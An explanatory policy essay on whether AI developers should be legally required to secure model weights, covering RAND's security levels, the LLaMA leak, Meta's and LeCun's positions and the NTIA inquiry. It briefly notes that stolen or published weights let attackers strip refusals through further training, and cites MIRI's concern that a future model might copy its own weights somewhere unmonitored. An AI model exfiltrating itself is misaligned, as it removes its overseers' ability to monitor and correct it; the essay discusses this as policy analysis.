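# Open-weight developers, Meta and the case against mandatory security for AI model weights

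## What a weight security mandate requires, and why some want one

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is, for most practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer produces the weights through training, in which a program processes enormous amounts of text and other data and keeps adjusting the numbers until the model gives useful output. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access. Others publish weights for anyone to download. A model released this way is called open-weight, whether or not its training data and code are public. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became the best-known American developer of open-weight models.

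A weight security mandate is a legal duty for developers to protect the weights of their most capable models against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. Some governments have imposed such a duty or considered doing so. Meta, Yann LeCun (for years its chief AI scientist) and various open-source groups have opposed rules that would limit the publication of weights. People in this debate often treat theft and publication as one subject, though they are separate.

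### Why a copy is as good as the original

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, issued a call for public comment titled *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. The definition does not tie these numbers to a machine or an owner. A copy has the same numbers, so it behaves just as the original does, and the owner may not notice that someone has made one.

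Copying is also much cheaper than training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that class cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

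A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, because it cannot disable the copies that strangers hold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Californian group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, told the NTIA that there is probably no way to regain control of a model whose weights have spread. It said that research on models that run only on particular hardware, and on models that resist retraining for chosen tasks, might reduce this problem.

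A developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone, which is impossible once it has published the weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

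So a public leak and a deliberate release put the same file into the same hands. The difference lies in who made the decision.

### Three kinds of rule

A weight security mandate requires a developer to prevent outsiders and unauthorised staff from accessing weights it has not published. For example, a law might require encrypted storage and limit access to a short list of employees.

A release restriction prohibits a developer from publishing weights, or requires it to wait or get approval first. For example, a law could require a government licence before anyone posts the weights of a model above some level of capability.

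A duty to control a model's use after release goes further, because it makes the developer responsible for what other people do with the model. A law might require the developer to be able to shut down every copy, including derivative models, which other people make by altering the original weights.

These are very different burdens for a company that wants to publish its weights. A security mandate adds expense and inconvenience only until release, after which there is nothing left to protect. RAND excluded open models from its study because it saw no value in securing particular copies of something already public. A release restriction can stop publication outright. A duty to control later use might stop it in practice, because if MIRI is right that developers lose control of weights once they release them, a developer could comply only by keeping the weights to itself.

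### The case for a mandate

Supporters' first argument is that a thief escapes the developer's controls. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, close accounts and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who steals the weights can run the model unmonitored and, as MIRI pointed out, remove the refusals at minimal cost with a modest amount of further training. MIRI was arguing about published weights, and wanted government to prevent releases that are against the public interest, but its technical point applies equally to stolen weights because the file is the same.

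One concern is that states might steal the weights. RAND's researchers collected some public indications of what states can do: US spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. In a 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic quoted Vice President Vance's warning that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Sella Nevo, one of RAND's authors, had said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that the worry was less about existing models than about future ones, which might plausibly matter for national security within two years.

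That guess has held up. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). An adversary that stole such discoveries, or made them itself, could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data.

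A rival can get a good part of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, an attacker collects a model's outputs in bulk and trains a different model on them, as Townsend explained in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A mandate that covers only theft of the file would not stop distillation. There is still a case for guarding weights, because distillation produces an imitation rather than the model itself, but no one can promise that a mandate would keep American capabilities out of Chinese hands.

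The remaining argument bears most directly on compulsion. A company has commercial reasons to prevent theft because it loses its investment if the weights leak, but its security budget need not reflect the harm the public may suffer in an attack that follows. RAND observed that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences well beyond its own organisation. Faisal reported the view of Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, that the labs could do much more and should be required to. MIRI, writing about AI development in general, argued that developers "should not be allowed to impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public".

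Competition makes this worse. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that real assurance would take the highest level of security, but that even a safety-minded company should not adopt it alone, partly because less careful rivals would rush ahead. The natural remedy is a rule that binds all companies at once. This is a better argument for a mandate than corporate negligence, because it applies even if every company means well.

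RAND wrote that policymakers need to be able to engage with companies on security "whether through regulation or voluntary commitments", but it did not ask for a law. It described its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### What protection would involve

The RAND study is still the common reference point, and company policies and news reports use its vocabulary. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine groups. Some are ordinary, such as stolen passwords, outdated software, or a forgotten extra copy on a less secure machine. Others involve bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, tampering with a supplier's code, or an armed break-in. Distillation is also listed, so a mandate that followed RAND closely would cover it to some extent. RAND found real-world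 precedents for the vast majority of the 38. It also stressed that strength against one group of attacks does not make up for weakness against another, because a thief needs only one way in.

They then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
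| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, sign-off by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
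| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on the size of frontier weights, which run to terabytes. If the hardware around them lets out only one megabit per second, a single terabyte takes about three months to leave, which gives defenders time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought the limit was extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought it was ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

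Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. On SL4 and SL5, opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. A legislator who wanted to write SL4 into law would therefore be taking a side in an unsettled technical dispute. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Work on SL5 has since begun, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first version of a standard in May.

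Weights are easier to guard than ideas because they are a single digital object, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the same method to the know-how behind the models, which is found in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation.

### How well developers guard their weights now

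*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve companies, including Meta, have published voluntary safety policies for their most advanced models, and that these policies commonly include protecting model weights.

The latest evidence on practice comes from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. In Faisal's account of that report, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, which is enough to keep out criminals but not a capable state. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about their precision, and the anonymous sourcing is also a weakness. But Anthropic's own risk report in August had already conceded that state attackers using novel chains of unknown software flaws were out of scope for its current safeguards,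 and added that no frontier developer met the bar of defending against them. The disagreement is about whether Anthropic has reached SL3, and nobody seems to be claiming SL4.

Security also fails in more ordinary ways. In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how three researchers in India had broken into OpenAI, though breaking into a company is only a step towards getting its weights. In March of that year, someone at Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions that leak in proposing that companies give extra protection to internal models riskier than any they have put on the market. The proposal concerns weights that are unreleased in the strict sense, and it asks for voluntary commitments.

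### The LLaMA leak

The best-known loss of weights so far was much simpler than a state operation. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in several sizes, but did not publish the weights. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access, which Meta would grant case by case under a noncommercial licence. On 3 March, within about a week of the first requests, someone posted a torrent, a link for sharing files directly between users' computers, on the message board 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. Someone then proposed adding the link to LLaMA's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, to mock the application process, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*.

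Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice, for the article *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. It also appeared to be sending takedown requests. GitHub forwarded one, which alleged copyright infringement, to a user whose copy then went offline, but the torrent had already made takedowns more or less pointless.

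Better security at Meta would hardly have helped prevent the LLaMA leak, because Meta was sending complete copies of the model to outsiders. RAND's list includes this kind of access, which the organisation itself approves. LLaMA was between an unreleased model and an open one for a week before it leaked.

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread (US Senate, 2023). They granted that open models help research and keep a few companies from dominating the field. Their questions covered all three kinds of rule without separating them. On security, they asked how Meta had vetted the researchers and what safeguards it had used to prevent the model's spread. On release, they asked whether it had a policy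 on which models should not be made public. On control of a model already in circulation, they asked what it had done to track the "distribution, repurposing, and end use" of LLaMA. They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the weights private and offering access through its own servers.

Meta instead widened access to its weights. In July 2023, six weeks after the letter, it released Llama 2, a better model than the one whose leaked copies it had been pursuing in March. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, and the licence allowed most commercial use. Meta released larger successors on similar terms.

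A security mandate would have applied to the events of March but, on its face, not to those of July. Open-weight developers still have reason to be wary, because the argument for securing weights rests on how dangerous they would be in the wrong hands, and publication makes them available to everyone. The question is whether a duty to guard weights threatens the freedom to publish them.

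## Meta's and Yann LeCun's case against relying on secrecy

Meta addressed theft most fully in March 2024, in its reply to the NTIA's call for comment. Most of the 48-page reply is about release restrictions, which Meta opposed. But the company also argued that keeping weights closed protects the public less than it appears to.

### The "illusion of security"

The argument in Meta's comment has four steps:

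1. A developer that keeps its weights closed can still lose them, through a security lapse, a leak, or an extraction attack that rebuilds the model from its outputs.
2. Once the weights are out, only the developer knows enough about the model to limit the harm, and even the developer may not know much.
3. Open models of similar ability exist already or soon will, so secrecy keeps little out of anyone's hands.
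4. Closed models are therefore not inherently safer, and they create an "illusion of security".

Hardly anyone disputes that closed weights can leak. As evidence of insider attacks, Meta's comment cited the arrest that month of a Chinese national in California for stealing AI trade secrets from Google. The leak of Meta's own first LLaMA model was a better example, but the comment left it out. It described that release as a limited one to researchers, whose feedback Meta used before opening the next version more widely.

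The claim about repair is more doubtful. Meta compared a stolen model with ordinary software. When someone finds a hole in a program, defenders share the fix widely, assuming that attackers know about the hole too. Meta argued that nobody outside the developer has examined a closed model, so nobody else is ready to help when it gets out. It credited the open-source community with finding and fixing four flaws: Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown. These are odd examples, because Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in proprietary processors, which outside researchers found anyway, and Shellshock went unnoticed for about 25 years in code that anyone could read.

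A bigger problem is that nobody can repair a copy of a model that someone else holds. Meta conceded that the developer of an open model cannot issue patches as a software company can, and, like MIRI, it knew of no reliable way to regain control of published weights. Outsiders can find out how a model fails and help to build defences around it, as they did in Meta's own examples. Bug reports on Llama 2 led to changes in the next generation of models and to better safety tools, and researchers who tricked the chatbot BlenderBot 2 into remembering misinformation helped to make BlenderBot 3 harder to fool. This work is useful, but an attacker who has the old weights can keep using them.

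Meta argued that open models were catching up, noting that Llama 2 beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks. But GPT-3 dated from 2020, and GPT-4 had been out for a year when Meta wrote. The comparison suggests that keeping a model's weights secret becomes less valuable as the model ages. It provides little evidence about the value of secrecy for new models, which a weight security mandate is mainly meant to protect.

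Meta's conclusion is milder than the phrase "illusion of security" suggests. The company advised against relying on secrecy "as the only means of safety and security" and said that every developer, open or closed, should act on the assumption that bad actors might obtain its weights. A supporter of mandatory security could accept all of this, since the risk of theft is a reason to test a model for dangerous abilities before anyone steals it and doesn't justify guarding it less.

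### What Meta undertook to guard

The NTIA also asked what safeguards could keep weights from getting out. Meta recommended access controls, secure infrastructure and the detection of insider and external threats, both for models a company never plans to publish and for models it has not published yet.

Meta had also signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments of July 2023, including one to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". In the comment, it promised to treat the unreleased weights of its frontier models as core intellectual property. It would keep them in a suitably secure environment and, until it had finished assessing a model for release, limit access to staff whose jobs required it. Meta said it already had an insider-threat programme as strong as the one for its most valuable trade secrets. It did not say what kind of attacker these measures would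 stop.

So the best-known American publisher of weights accepted, at least for itself, the main thing a security mandate would require. It is less clear whether Meta would accept a legal duty. It advised the government against "hard law" on AI at that time, because it expected rules written before common standards existed to be redundant or harmful. That advice would seem to cover a security mandate, but Meta was writing about AI regulation in general, and nowhere in the comment did it object specifically to a duty to secure unreleased weights. It also asked Congress for legislation to develop common standards, informed by the same White House commitments.

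### If rivals will steal the models anyway

Mark Zuckerberg argued in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that closing American models to keep them from China, as some people wanted, would fail. (Meta says "open source" for models whose weights it publishes under its own licence.) He said that rival states are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from operating in a way that would make theft harder. If models were closed, he expected a few big companies and America's adversaries to have the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without.

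This is an argument against a release restriction. The reasoning is that if China will get the model either way, it is better for Americans outside the big companies to get it too. That is reasonable if theft is close to certain.

But how easily weights can be stolen depends on how well companies guard them, which a mandate is supposed to change. Zuckerberg's own wording implies that companies could operate in a way that made theft harder, and that most had not done so. Maginative's *The Illusion of Open Source AI*, a rebuttal of Zuckerberg's position, called it "a non-sequitur" to give a dangerous technology away because an adversary might steal it. The rebuttal added that if AI is as dangerous as the companies suggest, the public should demand the highest standards of operational security from them.

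Maginative also asked why, if theft was so easy, China had not already stolen the leading closed models, and argued that Chinese progress had drawn mainly on open models such as Llama. The lack of known thefts doesn't show that none occurred, because a developer may never notice that someone has copied its weights. But if the claim about open models is roughly right, Chinese developers had gained more from published weights than from stolen ones.

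The letter also does not address who else gets the model when its weights are published. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, whereas publication gives them to everyone at once, including criminal gangs. Security that could stop those gangs would be worth having even if no company could ever keep out a top intelligence agency.

Zuckerberg's argument is strongest if the pessimists among RAND's experts are right about the most capable states, because closing a model would then not keep it from China for long. The recent security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic support his low opinion of the industry's defences. Supporters of a mandate share that opinion but disagree with him about whether companies could do much better, and he offers no argument on that point in his letter.

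### LeCun's separate case

LeCun no longer speaks for Meta. Fortune reported in December 2025 that he had announced his departure and was raising money for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a start-up that works on "world models", systems meant to understand physics and plan actions. He is now AMI Labs' executive chairman and a professor at New York University, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun*.

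LeCun's reasons also differ from Zuckerberg's, and theft plays almost no part in them. At a September hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023), Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether he wanted the law to require open models. LeCun said no, but added that they should not be "regulated out of existence". His view, and Meta's policy, was that "the way to make the technology safe is to actually make it open", although some people argued that future AI would be too dangerous to be accessible. He limited this to the basic technology, not the products companies build on it, and he had told the senators earlier that not every model can or should be open.

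LeCun worried about control over information. He expected people to get nearly everything they read through AI assistants, which would also become the store of all human knowledge. Such a system "cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous", he told Ossoff, because no single company could represent all the world's languages and cultures. This view is compatible with wanting companies to secure their weights until release.

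LeCun (2023) also argued in his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, that by publishing current AI tools, Americans could improve their models faster than potential adversaries could obtain them and build on them. This argument relies on speed and does not depend on theft being easy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who testified beside him, gave it some support by arguing that China is poor at spreading new technology through its economy. He counted 29 Chinese universities that met a baseline of quality in AI engineering, against 159 American ones. But Ding was less convinced that openness was right for specific, powerful models. He said that a company that sells access can set rules, and that OpenAI's rules kept Chinese developers out of ChatGPT. Meta could not do the same with published weights. Under questioning, LeCun confirmed that the Chinese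 company Alibaba had installed Llama 2 and was offering it on its cloud service outside China.

The bet looks less safe now. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the strongest American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But keeping those American models closed had not prevented this.

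At the hearing, Senator Martin Heinrich also asked LeCun whether any developer could judge if a model was safe to make open. LeCun replied that Meta had vetted the people who could download the first LLaMA, and that open language models had been around for three years without the feared harm materialising. He said the checks for Llama 2 were much more thorough, and that a group separate from its designers had spent thousands of hours trying to make it misbehave. He did not mention that the first model had leaked six months earlier despite the vetting.

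In his testimony, LeCun came closest to taking a position on securing unreleased weights when he supported the White House's voluntary commitments, which include protecting weights. Speaking for Meta, he called them a critical step that struck "a reasonable balance".

A year later he spoke out against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. He was responding to a letter in which more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged the governor to sign the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, had endorsed the letter. According to VentureBeat, LeCun has consistently held that fears of existential risk are premature and could harm open research.

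LeCun's 2026 statements are sharper and concern who may use AI. In June he attacked the American order that had led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, comparing it to banning the printing press. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him as saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no". The order restricted access to models on Anthropic's own servers, so it neither mandated security nor banned publishing weights. LeCun mentioned the printing press again in a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). He called the dangers of AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons "very widely overstated" and likened limiting access for security reasons to medieval obscurantism.

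The comparison with printing works as an argument against requiring a licence to publish model weights, since rulers once required printers to hold licences. It does not apply to a security mandate, which requires developers to protect weights they have not published.

LeCun also said in the speech that language models are not very smart except in coding and mathematics, where they can invent new things "a little bit". Those are the skills that matter for breaking into computers and breaking codes, so the exception is hard to reconcile with his confidence about the dangers. The NSA's December warning about cryptography suggests that the models are more capable in these areas than he described.

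A security mandate could cause serious problems for LeCun's own project, although he did not raise this in the speech. In Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues after leaving Meta, partners in many countries would train a shared model. Each would keep its data local and exchange only parameter vectors, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, as often as possible. Anyone can sign up on GitHub. A rule that confined unreleased weights to a few people on a closed network would be hard to reconcile with this way of working, even though the partners plan to give the finished model away. Meta does not have this problem because it trains its models in-house.

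### From Llama to Muse

In its 2024 comment, Meta called its approach to publishing models "not absolute" and named two it had withheld: Audiobox, which raised concerns about voice impersonation, and a model that decoded images from brain activity. Meta also said that publishing some models might not make business sense, given estimates that the next generation would cost more than $1 billion to train within a few years.

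In July 2025 Zuckerberg set out a plan for "personal superintelligence", AI beyond human ability that works for each individual. He wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open because of the risk from very advanced AI, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*. Nolan read this as a possible sign that Meta was preparing to scale back its open releases. In 2026 Meta did not release the weights of its new model, Muse Spark.

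Meta still defended the freedom to publish. In July 2026 it joined Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, as Axios reported. This was consistent with its 2024 argument that developers should decide for themselves how open to be. But a company with a closed frontier model has more to lose from theft than one about to publish its model.

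In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", the company would soon resume releasing some open models. He thus attributed the pause to the time it took to set up a new research division, without mentioning the risks he had raised a year earlier. Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them.

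### The balance of power and the two-month lead

In the essay, Zuckerberg shifted his case for openness from the failure of secrecy to the claim that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Likewise, the sole owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix the holes in their own systems. On this view, the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

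The hacking example depends on defenders being able to fix holes as fast as attackers find them. Zuckerberg expected this to be true in the long run, once AI can verify that most of the world's code is secure, but he admitted that critical systems need to be hardened faster in the near term.

Even if Zuckerberg is right, his argument does not require anyone to publish weights. Meta could give everyone a superintelligent lawyer through an app while keeping the model on its own servers, and most of the essay describes products of that kind. His argument is also a reason to guard unreleased weights, because a thief who takes a model before its release has an ability that nobody else outside the lab has, which is the imbalance he fears.

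Zuckerberg's main offer to government was for leading labs to share technical staff and intermediate checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. The government could then find and patch weaknesses in critical systems before the public got the model, with little or no delay to the release. (At the 2023 hearing, Ding had passed on a similar idea from the researcher Toby Shevlane, which was to let outside researchers study checkpoints.) Zuckerberg did not specify whether agencies would receive the files or use the models on the labs' servers. If they received the files, there would be more copies of unreleased weights to protect, in places the developer does not control.

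The essay does not mention the theft of weights, which is surprising because Zuckerberg put a very high value on even a small lead. He wrote that competitors copy innovations within months, but even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and that delaying American releases by a month could add significant risk to the country's lead. He supported export controls on chips because they slow foreign labs down.

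This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 letter. If rival states can easily steal a model, they can have it before its release, and much of a two-month lead disappears. The two positions can be reconciled. A thief still needs enough chips to run the model for millions of users, which may be part of why Zuckerberg wants the export controls. He may also think that a lead comes mostly from talent and products, which a thief can't copy onto a thumb drive. But if two months of exclusive possession are worth so much, the security that keeps a model exclusive is worth as much. If Meta meant to publish a model, a mandate would need to protect it for about two months.

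## What open-source groups argued and what the NTIA concluded

Meta's comment was one of 332 that the NTIA received. The inquiry began with an October 2023 executive order in which President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with published weights and then report to him. The NTIA asked for comments in February 2024 and held two public events. It published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), that July.

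The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that are good at, or could easily be made good at, seriously dangerous tasks such as designing weapons or breaking into computers. The NTIA asked how the risks of publishing such weights compare with the risks of keeping them private, what benefits publication brings, whether anyone can regain control of weights that have spread, and what the government should do. Questions like these lead to arguments about release restrictions, and the open-source groups mostly made arguments of that kind.

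### Hugging Face, GitHub and Public Knowledge

Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used platform for sharing AI models, tried to define when an open model is more dangerous than a hosted one. It wrote that any model, open or hosted, adds to the danger if it opens a new line of attack and makes attacks cheaper for people who could not build a suitable model themselves. Publishing the weights can add more danger than hosting the model if, in addition, the attacker needs to retrain the model in ways the hosted service does not allow, software can easily recognise malicious content, and the hosted model's safeguards withstand basic evasion. For example, hosting gives little protection if a filter can't tell malware from ordinary code.

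The company also concluded that "relying on cost or trade secrets" was unlikely to confine the best models to their current developers, citing a report that Databricks had trained a competitive model for $10 million. It added that researchers had extracted part of a commercial model through its public interface. Securing the servers that store a model's weights does not stop others from training a competing model or extracting part of the original in this way.

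GitHub (2024) argued that most of what people put on the internet stays obscure, so a model becomes widely available only if developers discover it, usually through platforms that can moderate what they host. GitHub therefore wanted governments to monitor those channels and regulate finished AI systems and their uses, not models. The LLaMA leak fits this theory poorly, because GitHub's own takedown made almost no difference. Platforms probably have more influence over obscure models than over the ones people badly want.

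GitHub also said that society should build resilience to misuse instead of relying on "security through obscurity", which in software means counting on attackers not to know how a system works. Guarding unreleased weights is more like guarding a password, which stays secret even in the most open system. None of the principles GitHub set out at the start of its comment concerned theft. It conceded that open models could make a real difference to criminals and individuals, who, unlike states, might not be able to build powerful models themselves.

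Public Knowledge, a Washington group that campaigns on technology policy, wanted closed developers to have more duties than open ones because outsiders cannot examine closed models. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, did not say whether those duties should include protecting weights from theft. For open models, they proposed applying the lenient liability rules for software to developers whose models passed safety tests before release. Developers who skipped certification would be strictly liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen.

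This proposal is tougher than one might expect from a defender of openness. Certification would be formally optional, but a small developer could hardly risk strict liability for what strangers do with a model it no longer controls, so in practice it might have to either pass the tests or not publish.

### MIRI and CNAS

The critics agreed with much of this. MIRI thought that current models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe and that publishing them helped outside researchers. Much of the dispute was about who had the burden of proof while evidence was lacking. MIRI wanted developers to release weights only when they could be confident of causing no significant harm, and it said that no one could yet establish this for a powerful model. Testers may miss an ability that someone later brings out with a new prompting technique, added tools or further training. GitHub put the burden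 on those who wanted restrictions, arguing that the evidence of marginal risk did not justify them.

MIRI said more about protecting weights than the open-source groups did. It pointed out that weights are safer when stored in fewer, better-defended places, and that putting models on consumer devices makes leaks more likely. It also raised the possibility that a future model might copy its own weights to a place where nobody can monitor it, which is a reason for security inside the lab even if no outsider tries to break in.

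The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, criticized the comparison with open-source software. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, argued that publishing code helps people find flaws that would hurt its users. With a powerful AI model, people also worry that the users will hurt others, and publishing the weights makes that easier. Humans can't read weights, so volunteers can't search them for bugs as they can with code.

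Withers also worried that a government with private records of past hacking operations could train an open model on them and get a better weapon than the model its developer had tested. Published weights also let Chinese labs skip training runs that American chip controls were meant to prevent. As a compromise, he suggested encouraging the spread of American models about as good as China's, or slightly better, and discouraging the spread of the most advanced ones. This compromise depends on the United States keeping its lead.

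### Marginal risk, worked through

According to the NTIA, commenters generally agreed that the government should judge open models by their marginal risk. For example, suppose a small criminal gang wants to break into a hospital's network.

The gang can already download Metasploit, a free kit of ready-made attacks. The kit works if the hospital has left a well-known security hole open and someone in the gang knows how to use it, but it won't get them into a better-defended hospital.

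A closed model might supply the missing skill, but the gang has to trick it into helping, and the company hosting it can read the requests and close the account. OpenAI told the NTIA that it had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using ChatGPT. The NTIA also concluded from this that attackers may use closed models even when open ones are available.

A gang with an open model can remove the model's refusals, train it further on the gang's own past attacks and run it without anyone monitoring its use.

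The marginal risk of publishing the model is the difference between this last situation and the better of the other two. Publication adds nothing if Metasploit would have been enough, and little if a simple trick gets the same help from a closed model. The difference is large when the attack takes skill the gang lacks and a hosting company would have caught it. In 2024 the NTIA found the marginal risk for hacking unclear, and thought it might be greatest in the near term for phishing and similar deception.

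The NTIA also compared future releases with the open models already available. If a criminal gang can already download an equally good model, another one barely helps it. This reasoning makes sense for a single decision, but a long series of small improvements could each pass the test and still add up to a large one. The NTIA recognized part of this problem and warned that having one unsafe model in circulation does not make it wise to publish another.

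The hospital example assumes that the closed model stays closed. A gang that steals the weights is in the same position as one that downloads them. Weak security therefore makes publication look less risky by comparison, and an effective mandate would widen the difference in risk between open and closed models. Open-weight developers have some reason to worry about that, since it would strengthen the case for restricting release even though the mandate itself would not restrict it.

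### What the NTIA recommended

The NTIA considered three policies:

1. Restrict the publication of weights, for example through bans, export controls, licences or staged release.
2. Keep evaluating open and closed models, and build the capacity to respond.
3. Accept openness, or promote it through subsidies and government purchasing.

The NTIA chose the second option. It found the evidence insufficient to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It also recommended keeping the option of restricting certain classes of future model. The NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of these risks.

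The NTIA still wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before anyone published their weights. It also wanted audits of some closed models, compulsory where the law allowed, because what closed models can do indicates what open ones will later be able to do.

All of this concerns the release of model weights. None of the recommendations in the NTIA's summary deals with the theft of closed weights, and the agency's call for secure storage concerned research gathered through monitoring. Anyone who cites the report against a weight security mandate is relying on it for a question the agency did not decide.

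### Evidence that may come too late

The NTIA acknowledged a weakness in its plan. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify a restriction "might arise only after" someone has released a dangerous model, when a restriction is of little use.

The NTIA proposed watching closed models for dangerous abilities. Its *Recommendations* calls the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it the "policymaking runway". When a dangerous ability appeared in a closed model, the government would have that long to decide whether to keep it out of open ones. The agency also argued that a ban would cut off evidence, since researchers learn a good deal from open models. That argument is fair for models in general but weaker for the most dangerous abilities, which a government could test for before release, as the NTIA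 itself proposed.

The plan works only if the government can act in the time available. The NTIA published its report nine months after the president's order and recommended gathering more evidence.

### A shorter runway

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models, which was closer to the NTIA's third option. The plan also called for testing frontier models for national security risks. The NTIA had suggested that restrictions on models might be based on export law. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic used export licensing, but only for hosted models.

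In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

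The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models of February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack on its own. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on that network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier, so the headline range somewhat understates DeepSeek's lag.

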